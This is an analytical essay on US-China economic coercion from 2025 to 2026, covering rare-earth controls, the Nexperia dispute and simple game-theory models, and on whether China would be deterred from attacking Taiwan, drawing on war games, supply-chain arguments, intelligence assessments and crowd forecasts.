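The next round began on 2 April 2025, when Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. By mid-April each country had raised its tariffs on the other above 100 per cent. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was playing with "a pair of twos", because it sold the United States about five times as much as it bought in return. But trade volumes were a poor guide to the harm China could do. Judging by Akimitsu's figures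 on chokepoints, losing a cheap input can do damage far out of proportion to its price.

Cost-benefit reasoning predicted that both sides would back away from tariffs high enough to stop most of their trade. They did so in Geneva in May, and the White House presented the outcome as an American victory in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). But China's licensing system survived the truce. In *As the trade war resumes*, Lipsky (2025) blames it for shortages at Ford factories in Michigan in June and says it arguably pushed Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate. Bessent had expected China to give way, but the United States learned how quickly China could hurt it.

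### October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to any company at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls* reports that this "affiliates rule" raised the number of restricted Chinese firms from about 1,400 to an estimated 20,000. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on much of the technology for processing them. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares this claim to a rule the United States has long used for chips. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and said he might cancel his meeting with Xi.

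The affiliates rule closed a known loophole, and there is little sign that Washington expected a major response. Trump called China's reply "absolutely unheard of in International Trade". In another post the same day, quoted in NTD's *Analysts Anticipate Escalating Tensions as Beijing Imposes Rare Earth Controls, Washington Retaliates*, he wrote that American monopolies were "much stronger and more far reaching than China's". Beijing's expectations are harder to establish. Lipsky suggests that it may have wrongly expected Trump to hold back, but he thinks it was probably watching a Supreme Court case, due for argument in early November, that could take away Trump's power to impose the tariffs.

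Some on Wall Street thought Beijing had gone too far. In late October, *China's rare earth limits may have 'gone too far this time'* (Ma, 2025) reported that European and Japanese officials had joined the United States in denouncing the controls, and that China was reluctant to ease them. Trump expected both sides to make concessions, and they did. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. In an interview quoted by Kharon, Bessent said the US suspension was "in return for" the Chinese one.

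Both sides retreated, but only partly. China put off only its latest escalation, according to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025). The American chip controls remained in place. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, partly by issuing general licences for American users and their suppliers, according to Fortune (2025). Yet Beijing kept the restriction that had already worked, since the case-by-case licences of April 2025 are still in force, according to Global Rift. American officials were still complaining in September 2026 that deliveries fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

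Cost-benefit reasoning was a much better guide to how the round would end than to whether it would start. A forecaster using it on 10 October would have correctly predicted that the two sides would not both accept a prolonged cut-off. In late September, though, the same forecaster would probably have ruled out either side risking the Geneva truce, which was wrong.

### A small mistake in a game of chicken

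In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The same game, with invented payoffs, can model the October round. Washington imposes a new control, and Beijing either accepts it or retaliates. If Beijing retaliates, Washington either withdraws the control or holds firm.

| Outcome | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
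| No new control | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing accepts the control | +10 | −20 |
| Beijing retaliates, Washington withdraws | −20 | +10 |
| Beijing retaliates, Washington holds firm | −40 | −38 |

Beijing can't see Washington's payoffs and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington will hold firm. The expected payoff from retaliating is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 38, or −18.8. Beijing retaliates because this is slightly better than the −20 from accepting the control.

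Washington understands all this but overestimates Beijing's loss from a full clash by only about a tenth, at 42 instead of 38. It therefore calculates that retaliating is worth −21.2 to Beijing and expects Beijing to accept the control. Washington imposes the control to gain 10, but Beijing retaliates, and Washington has to choose between losing 20 and losing 40.

A truce can then help both sides. If suspending all the new measures leaves each side at −5 because of the disruption so far, Washington does better than it would by withdrawing alone, and Beijing does better than the −18.8 it expects from continuing.

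Washington could have avoided the mistake by allowing for its own uncertainty. Suppose its best estimate of Beijing's pain is 42, with a standard deviation of 5. Beijing retaliates if the true figure is below 40, which has about a 34 per cent chance of being the case. If Washington would have to withdraw the control after retaliation, imposing it is worthwhile only when that chance is below one in three, so Washington should narrowly decide against it.

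If Washington can instead count on a truce with a payoff of −5, the control is worth imposing as long as the chance of retaliation is below two in three. The prospect of an easy truce therefore encourages governments to start new rounds of coercion. This may be one reason the United States and China have repeatedly come close to a trade war.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes cheap diodes and transistors for cars and many other products. It makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Europe. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia. The United States put Wingtech on a restricted list in December 2024.

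The affiliates rule would therefore have restricted Nexperia too. American officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block the company's decisions. The Dutch government said it feared losing technology and production that Europe would need in an emergency, and denied that Washington had prompted it to act. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang a few days later.

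On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting finished chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. These chips are simple, but carmakers can't easily design them out. Replacing older chips with advanced ones requires re-engineering and, in industries such as carmaking, recertification (Kumar, 2026, *The Endless Chip War*). In late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan after a dispute with the Chinese managers over payment and control.

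The South China Morning Post's *Trump-Xi deal* reported that Beijing agreed, under its truce with the United States, to take steps to let the Chinese plants resume shipments. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the court's measures stayed in force and wafer deliveries did not restart, so the company remained split in two.

Both halves have since suffered financially. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch company's revenue held steady at $2.04 billion in 2025, but that losing five Chinese subsidiaries led to one-off losses equal to well over half of that. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that shares in Wingtech, which lost control of Nexperia, fell by more than 70 per cent between the start of 2026 and mid-November, when the Dutch court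 imposed new restrictions on Wingtech.

The Chinese unit found other wafers. Its top executive says it began mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, so its account of the recovery deserves some caution. But Nexperia clearly takes the competition seriously. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that it is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

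A forecaster who knew about Dongguan would have correctly predicted that Beijing would use the plant as leverage, but would have wrongly expected the Dutch government to foresee this and hold back. The government intervened under a law meant to keep essential goods available, and the intervention contributed to a shortage. When the ministry announced the intervention on 12 October, eight days after China's export ban, it said that regular production could continue. This suggests that officials had badly underestimated how much they depended on China.

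The Dutch government may also have accepted the risk knowingly. Karremans later said he would do the same again. If he believed that Zhang was steadily moving the company's technology to China, and that American restrictions were about to hit it anyway, the status quo was already poor. In the basic model, a low enough S can justify a risky step. That may explain why he acted, but it doesn't explain why the ministry expected production to continue.

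Nexperia is the clearest example in this contest of damage neither side wanted, although China gained a separate supply chain that offsets some of its losses. The dispute also shows the limits of treating a state as one actor. A minister, a court and two groups of managers each controlled part of it, so the truce between Trump and Xi could not settle it. The October controls were easier to reverse because each government could suspend its own rules.

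### After the truce

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older AI chip, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The two governments kept their truce in 2026 but continued to add smaller restrictions. In August China tightened its controls on drone exports and penalised six American organisations, in reply to American restrictions on Chinese companies. China called its response "overall restrained" and threatened further measures if Washington added new restrictions, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

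On 9 November both governments extended the truce by two months. China kept its October 2025 controls on hold until 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspended the affiliates rule until the same date. Matching deadlines make it easy for each side to punish the other for cheating, but they also let one failed negotiation bring back both sets of controls at once.

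A week later Washington issued a rule against renting AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for training a leading model. Most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the chips could be diverted to China.

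After October 2025, a forecaster would have expected Washington to avoid restricting China's remote access to advanced chips three days before a summit, or Beijing to retaliate hard if it did. Trump knew the danger. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that he suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's report of 17 November (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

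The rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day and showed "close rapport", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Five days later, China extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The pause had been due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. However, it kept its ban on exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

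Washington's decision to go ahead is the closest thing to calling a bluff in these rounds. But the Chinese threat had no deadline, and Beijing may be saving its response for the January negotiations. Vague threats let a government back down quietly, so outsiders have trouble counting how often bluffs fail.

### What carries over to a military crisis

These rounds give deterrence logic some support. Twice in 2025, leaders who had publicly threatened each other pulled back once the likely damage was clear, even though each blamed the other and had to face a domestic audience after an embarrassing retreat.

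But in a trade dispute, leaders could see the mistake and correct it. A government can suspend a rule with a signature and most shipments will resume, but nobody can bring back a sunken ship and its crew. In the chicken example, with a truce available, Washington could risk imposing the control if the chance of retaliation was below 67 per cent. If retaliation led straight to a war, with a loss of 400 for Washington, the limit would fall to about 2.4 per cent. Rational leaders should therefore be much more careful in a military crisis, as deterrence theory predicts. If they still made the same small error about a rival's pain, it would do far more harm.

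Leaders also had time to bargain. China announced its controls on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the truce, and some were not due to take effect until 8 November. By contrast, commanders who think missiles are about to launch may have only minutes to decide.

Striking first also brought little advantage. A ban on rare earths would hurt about as much next month as today, so a government can wait to see whether talks work, though the target can use the delay to stockpile or find other suppliers. Over several years, a commitment problem could arise, because China's leverage will shrink as new mines open elsewhere and America's as Chinese chips improve. Each government may then be tempted to use its leverage before losing it.

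Economic pain can also push a government towards war instead of retreat, as the oil embargo did with Japan in 1941. Neither side in 2025 faced losses on that scale or thought that waiting would ruin it. The retreats are therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought a cut-off threatened its survival.

The misjudgements in these disputes are probably a better guide to war than the retreats are. Bessent underestimated China's leverage, Washington seems not to have expected China's response to its affiliates rule, and the Dutch ministry thought Nexperia's production could continue. Officials made these mistakes in peacetime about trade they could measure. A rival's resolve in war is much harder to observe, so forecasters should expect errors about it to be at least as large.

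## Whether China would be deterred from attacking Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that has governed itself since 1949, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan most of its weapons, but no treaty obliges it to fight. To forecast whether China will attack, an analyst needs to estimate how much Beijing values unification, whether its forces could win, whether the United States and Japan would intervene, what war would do to China's economy, and what Beijing expects to lose by waiting.

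### What Beijing would be weighing

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit. Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. The value of the prize (V) is therefore high, but this is little help in predicting when China might attack, because the Communist Party has wanted Taiwan since 1949 and has not invaded. The party would also prefer an intact island to a ruined one, so conquest is worth less to it than a peaceful takeover.

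China's chance of winning (π) is harder to judge. American intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that Chinese officials think an amphibious invasion would "carry a high risk of failure" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). But China's forces are growing quickly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said on 5 December 2026 that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months (reported in Altman, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, 2026).

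The chance of intervention (q) depends on the American and Japanese governments. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist force against Taiwan, but leaves open whether it would use that capacity. Joe Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend the island, while Donald Trump has avoided saying whether they would. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. American aircraft would need bases in Japan, so Tokyo's decision affects π as well as q. China could improve its odds in the first days by striking those bases, but it would then almost certainly have to fight Japan too.

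On the cost of war (C), Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by about 17 per cent in the first year and America's by about 7 per cent. It estimated that a blockade would reduce China's by about 9 per cent and America's by about 3 per cent. China would suffer some of this loss even if it fought Taiwan alone. American agencies expect a conflict to disrupt technology supply chains and shake markets whether or not the United States intervenes, according to Particle News' *US intelligence*.

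The basic model assumes that the challenger gets the prize if the defender does not intervene. But Taiwan could fight even if nobody helped it, so a forecaster needs separate estimates for a war against Taiwan alone and a war in which others intervene. Suppose unification is worth 100 to China. Against Taiwan alone, China has a 70 per cent chance of winning and loses 40 in the fighting, so invading is worth 30. If the United States and Japan join in, China's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent and its losses rise to 70, so invading is worth −50. If the probability of intervention is q, the expected value of invading is 30 − 80q.

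| Value of the status quo to Beijing (S) | Invading pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 40 | never pays |
| 25 | 6% |
| 15 | 19% |
| 0 | 38% |

If Beijing values the status quo at 40, it does not invade even when it is certain that Taiwan will fight alone. American resolve affects Beijing's decision only when Beijing expects much less from waiting.

Beijing currently seems to think waiting is worthwhile. American officials told Reuters that they considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), mainly because an anti-corruption campaign has delayed the military's preparations and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 presidential election. Some Chinese officials hope for a government more open to unification. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wins a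 fourth term instead, particularly under the current president, Lai Ching-te, the American officials think Beijing may consider force more seriously.

The DPP's prospects have improved since then. It won 10 of the 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022, and Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that this makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. But the result is a weak signal, because the party did badly in the 2022 local elections and still won the presidency in January 2024. It also failed this time to unseat the opposition Kuomintang in Taipei and New Taipei.

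Since visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". The delay leaves Taiwan weaker and probably lowers Beijing's estimate of q, but it also gives Beijing a reason to wait for further concessions. If Congress or a later president sent the weapons, Taiwan would be better defended, but Beijing might have less reason to wait. An analyst who looks only at the military balance will miss this effect on Beijing's willingness to wait.

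### Invasion, blockade, quarantine and the outlying islands

China could use force without trying to conquer the main island.

| Operation | What China would do | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Land an army and take Taipei | China loses much of that army, and perhaps the party's authority |
| Blockade | Cut off trade with warships, mines and missiles | Beijing retreats in public or faces a wider war |
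| Quarantine | Send coast guard ships to inspect or turn back merchant ships | Beijing can end the inspections and claim they did their job |
| Seizing outlying islands | Take Pratas, Kinmen or Matsu | Military failure is unlikely, but Taiwan and its partners rearm |

An invasion is the easiest form of attack to deter by denial, because China has to get an army across more than 100 kilometres of water and keep it supplied. A blockade would be easier for China's forces to carry out. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so Beijing could wait for shortages to force Taiwan's government to negotiate. The United States would then have to decide whether to escort merchant ships through waters that China had declared closed.

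A quarantine would leave Washington with a more awkward choice. Chinese coast guard officers would claim to be enforcing customs law, and anyone who wanted to stop them might have to fire first. Suppose Beijing thinks an unopposed quarantine has an even chance of winning it some control over Taiwan's trade. Success would be worth 20 to Beijing, and the attempt would set it back 5 whether or not it succeeded, so on average it would gain 5. If the United States resists, the chance of success falls to 10 per cent and the setback grows to 15, so on average Beijing would lose 13. It therefore expects to gain from a quarantine if the chance of resistance is below 28 per cent. This is true even when the status quo is worth 40 and an invasion would never be worthwhile, because a failed quarantine would mostly return Beijing to where it started.

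The Taiwan Relations Act covers Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but not Kinmen, Matsu or Pratas, so the United States would be much less likely to intervene if China attacked those three. Kinmen lies within sight of the Chinese coast, and Pratas is a remote islet with a small garrison. China could probably take any of the three, but it would gain little and would frighten Taiwan and Japan into arming faster. In 1958 China shelled Kinmen for weeks without landing. Mao Zedong later explained that he preferred to leave the islands in Taiwanese hands because they tied Taiwan to the mainland. The harm to its other goals, rather than the prospect of losing the battle, restrains Beijing here.

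### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories protects the island from attack. It could deter China by increasing what China would lose in a war, or by making the United States more likely to fight.

In the invasion example, suppose the status quo is worth 15 to China and q, the chance of American intervention, is 10 per cent. Invading is worth 22, so China attacks. If losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China by another 10, invading is worth only 12 and China holds back. If the chips instead raise q to 20 per cent, invading is worth 14 and China also holds back.

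Hsiao's evidence suggests that the effect on China's losses is weakening. Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign factories, including TSMC's. Hsiao points out that a government planning to seize Taiwan's factories would have little reason to stop its companies from using them, which is a good argument against the fear that China would invade to get the chips. But a successful ban would also leave China with less to lose if the factories stopped.

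American dependence on Taiwan, meanwhile, has grown. Nvidia's latest AI system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first custom chip. Hsiao wants Washington to use this dependence to make the case for stability to both Americans and Beijing. The shield may therefore now rely more on American dependence than on Chinese dependence, and it will protect Taiwan only if Chinese leaders believe that Americans would fight for chips.

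Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, thinks that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify a war with a nuclear power in its own neighbourhood. TSMC is spending about $250 billion on ten plants in the United States. Goldstein welcomes the plants but worries that the investment could come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection.

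Goldstein argues about what the United States should do, but a forecaster has to estimate what it would do. If many American voters and officials come to agree with him, q will fall. The new plants could also reduce q directly, because the United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips if it made more of its own. Goldstein expects the investment to bring the United States and Taiwan closer, which is possible while the plants still depend on Taiwanese engineers and suppliers. Either effect will probably be slow. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but Hsiao notes that shortages of labour and water may delay the plants until after the most important years of the AI race.

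### Chokepoints beyond Taiwan

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that people who talk about a "silicon shield" misunderstand how Taiwan's chip industry deters China. If TSMC could make its best chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong reason to invade, since it could capture the factories and run them. But TSMC needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States and elsewhere, and China would not gain these suppliers by conquering Taiwan. Pham and Scholten call this interdependence a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

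Pham and Scholten contrast chips with goods that an army can take. Russia went after Ukrainian land and raw materials, and Japan seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War. Exporters of ordinary goods can also find new buyers, as Russia did for its energy after 2022. Pham and Scholten therefore think that what two countries trade matters more than how much. On this view, a country exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is safer than one exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel.

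The underlying study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the argument by examining whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record the conditions present in each case and look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. They might find, for instance, that crises between countries that shared a supply chain and a common ally rarely led to fighting. A second part examines the role of the semiconductor supply chain in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. Pham and Scholten conclude that complex supply chains on the whole reduce conflict, and that governments may unintentionally endanger peace by bringing production home.

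The design covers many more cases than a study of Taiwan alone would, but every case is already a crisis, so the selection effect applies. If supply chains stop some disputes from becoming crises, the study understates their value. If governments build such supply chains mainly with countries they do not expect to fight, the study could overstate that value. Complex supply chains also spread mostly after the 1980s, when great powers had other reasons to avoid war. None of the earlier crises involved a factory complex as important as Taiwan's.

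A larger problem is that unusable factories deter only an attacker who wants the factories. If Hsiao is right that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, the chokepoints remove one motive for attacking but barely reduce V. They could still raise C, because China would lose foreign machines and chemicals that its own chipmakers use. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines, so threatening to withhold them in a war adds nothing. The threat still matters for older machines, spare parts and Japanese chemicals.

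### When trade gives a reason to attack

In the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, leaders care more about the trade they expect in the future than the trade they have now. A state that depends heavily on foreign trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects access to continue, but once it expects to lose access, that dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker. Japan under the oil embargo of 1941 is one of his main examples.

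Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 10 points to China, and losing it would do 10 points of harm. The trade adds 8 points to the value of peace if Beijing thinks access has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, but subtracts 6 if it puts the chance at 20 per cent. That change in expectations lowers the value of peace by 14 points, even if no shipment stops. In the invasion example, lowering the value of peace from 30 to 16 would make an attack worthwhile when q is below 17.5 per cent, whereas before it was never worthwhile.

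American export controls since 2022 have probably made Beijing less confident that it will keep getting foreign technology. They also give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips, which eventually makes a cut-off less harmful. Copeland's theory suggests that the most dangerous time is before then, when China still needs foreign technology but no longer expects to get it.

Pham and Scholten reply that conquest can replace trade only in goods that an army can capture. Japan could seize oil in 1941, but invading Taiwan would not give China a Dutch company's expertise, so the closest parallel between the two cases fails. China might also attack, however, to keep chips from the United States. If export controls have already cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, destroying TSMC would hurt the American AI industry more than its Chinese rivals. A leader who cares mainly about the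 gap between the two countries could count that as a gain. China's economy would still suffer badly, so this gain would matter only to a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power.

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a more drastic use of the factories. They doubted that the United States could stop an invasion at an acceptable risk, so they wanted Taiwan to threaten that it would destroy TSMC's plants as soon as China invaded. China would then conquer an island without its most valuable industry, and Chinese manufacturers would run short of chips. They recommended pairing the threat with assurances that Washington would not support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing could live with the status quo.

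The assurances are the better part of the proposal, because they raise S. The threat is hard to believe, as is usual with deterrence by punishment, because Taiwan's leaders would have to wreck their own economy during a war they still hoped to win. McKinney and Harris suggested making the destruction automatic, but a government can switch off its own automatic system. Explosives may not be necessary, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines remotely. If Pham and Scholten are right, the factories would soon stop working without foreign supplies anyway. Destroying them would also remove one reason for the United States to keep fighting.

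### What the war games found

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run the best-known public war games on Taiwan. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion set in 2026. They ran the game 24 times with different assumptions, and in most runs the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the landing. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone.

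The winning side also suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, between 10 and 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, and about 3,200 of its troops died in the first three weeks. China lost nearly 140 ships and 155 aircraft, about 10,000 of its troops died, and tens of thousands were captured. Chinese missiles destroyed most of the American and Japanese aircraft on the ground, which gives Beijing a reason to strike the bases first if it expects the United States to intervene.

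The results depended on Taiwan's army holding out, on American forces joining the war immediately and using Japanese bases, and on enough long-range anti-ship missiles. In the game, the United States used up its best anti-ship missiles within about a week. Paparo said in December 2026 that the American war with Iran had left most of the anti-ship stockpile intact. Altman cites budget documents indicating that American forces fired some of these missiles in the Middle East, though apparently not many.

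The same researchers ran 26 war games of a blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025). In 21 of them, they fixed how far each side would escalate. The other five were free-play games, in which the players decided. Energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness, and its natural gas ran out after about ten days. Convoys could bring in supplies, but only with heavy losses of ships and lives. In the worst free-play game, the fighting spread to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland, Japan and the American island of Guam. *Lights Out?* concludes that Beijing could not blockade Taiwan without significant losses and risks.

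These games are evidence about what would happen after an attack began. The invasion game required the players representing China to invade, and nobody asked them whether the Chinese government would choose to do so. The number of Chinese defeats therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability of peace. Many analysts treated the likely failure of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as a reason to expect no attack, but Russia invaded anyway, and the invasion went badly.

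The prospect of a more destructive war can weaken deterrence if it frightens the defender more than the attacker. In the invasion example, with the status quo worth 15 and q at 20 per cent, invading is worth 14, so China holds back. Suppose a war game persuades everyone that war with the United States would hurt China by 90 instead of 70. Invading is then worth 30 − 100q, or 10 if q stays at 20 per cent, which strengthens deterrence. But if Beijing also concludes that Americans will not accept losing two carriers, and cuts q to 10 per cent, invading is worth 20, more than the status quo, and China attacks.

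Xi's generals have presumably run secret war games with different assumptions from the published American ones. If they have shown him a quick Chinese victory, the American results will do little to deter him.

### How each side could misread the other

Washington has deliberately left unclear whether it would defend Taiwan, partly to deter China and partly to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence. Beijing could read this ambiguity as a sign that the United States would stay out, and Trump's remarks may encourage that reading. In 2025 he said Xi had told him China would not invade while Trump was president. This treats Chinese restraint as a personal promise to Trump and leaves out any threat of American force.

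American policy on Taiwan has changed suddenly before. In January 1950 Harry Truman announced that the United States would not defend the island militarily, and China began preparing an invasion. On 27 June, two days after North Korea invaded the South, Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese analyst in May 1950 could have had all the available evidence and still put q far too low, because Truman himself didn't know what he would do.

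China is also trying to lower q. Focus Taiwan reported that American agencies think China is developing forces to deter American intervention as well as to take Taiwan. During Trump's visit in May 2026, Xi warned him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. Each government sees its own warnings as defensive. If Washington responds by moving forces closer, Beijing may conclude that intervention is certain and that it should strike American bases while it still can.

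Large military drills also make it hard to tell when an attack is coming. Suppose the chance of an attack is 3 per cent a year, China holds three large drills a year, and any attack would begin under cover of one. Each drill then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. A government that mobilised every time would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and its officials would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Observers also disagree about the drills themselves. Paparo described China's exercises in 2026 as its largest ever, while an official who spoke to Reuters said that the drills of 2025 had been smaller and those of 2026 had recovered somewhat. If close observers disagree this much about the size of the exercises, they may also disagree about the purpose of the next one.

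Preparations that a drill would not need, such as large stocks of blood or the requisitioning of many civilian ferries, are better evidence of a coming invasion. They also take time, so they would give some warning. But China has concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must move fast, according to the same official, so it may try to keep that warning short.

It is hard to know what Xi hears from his officers. Purges have left only Xi and one other active member on the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body that runs the armed forces. The officers who remain have good reason not to disappoint him. That could lead them to exaggerate the military's readiness, as Vladimir Putin's subordinates seem to have done before 2022. It could also lead them to stress how much work is left, since a general who promises victory will have to deliver it. American officials believe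 that Chinese commanders are dissatisfied with their readiness, while Paparo thinks that China's confidence is growing, and both could be true if the commanders' doubts do not reach Xi.

Xi may be too confident in the military because he led the purges himself. Having removed the officers he considered corrupt, he may believe the force is now more honest and capable, but his evidence for that would come from the men he promoted.

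Beliefs about AI could hasten or delay an attack. Beijing has a reason to act earlier if it expects American AI to make Taiwan much harder to take by 2030, and a reason to wait if it expects to catch up. Hsiao reports that most people put the American lead at months instead of years, but the true gap is hard to measure, so either expectation is plausible.

Taiwan could also become a target in the AI race. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI could interrupt TSMC's exports instead of bombing a data centre in the United States. Washington might then see even a limited quarantine as an attempt to win the AI race, when Beijing meant it as pressure on Taipei. In the quarantine example, Beijing needed the chance of resistance to be below 28 per cent. It could badly underestimate that chance if it considered only how much Americans cared about Taiwan and not how much they cared about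 chips.

### Official assessments and crowd forecasts

The latest official US assessment dates from 18 March 2026. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that China was developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force but would probably try to create the conditions for an eventual peaceful unification, "short of conflict". American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable.

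The US judged in March that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. Some people saw this as a reversal, because the CIA's director had said in 2023 that Xi had ordered his forces to be ready by that year. According to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Pentagon had also judged in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. All three statements can be true, because China can prepare for a war without planning to start one. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists thought the March judgement was faulty. Some caution is justified, because plans can change within a year and agencies find intentions harder to observe than ships.

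Experts who gave dates for a war have done poorly. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, reviews several of their predictions. In 2022 Admiral Mike Gilday said that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, warned in 2021 that China might invade within two years, and repeated the warning in 2023. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro put the chance of some use of force within five years of 2022 at 100 per cent, so her prediction remains open until 2027. Predicting no war each year would have been more accurate than all the predictions whose dates have passed, but it would also fail to forecast a war if one came.

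Crowd forecasts give probabilities for particular dates. The main question on Metaculus is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). Its entry for 2025 closed on 1 January 2025, so "2028" means before 2028 begins.

| Exact question | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years? (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 20% by 2028, 30% by 2030, 41% by 2035 |
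| The same question | November 2025 | 10% by 2028 |
| Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years? (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 40% for 2030, 70% for 2035 |
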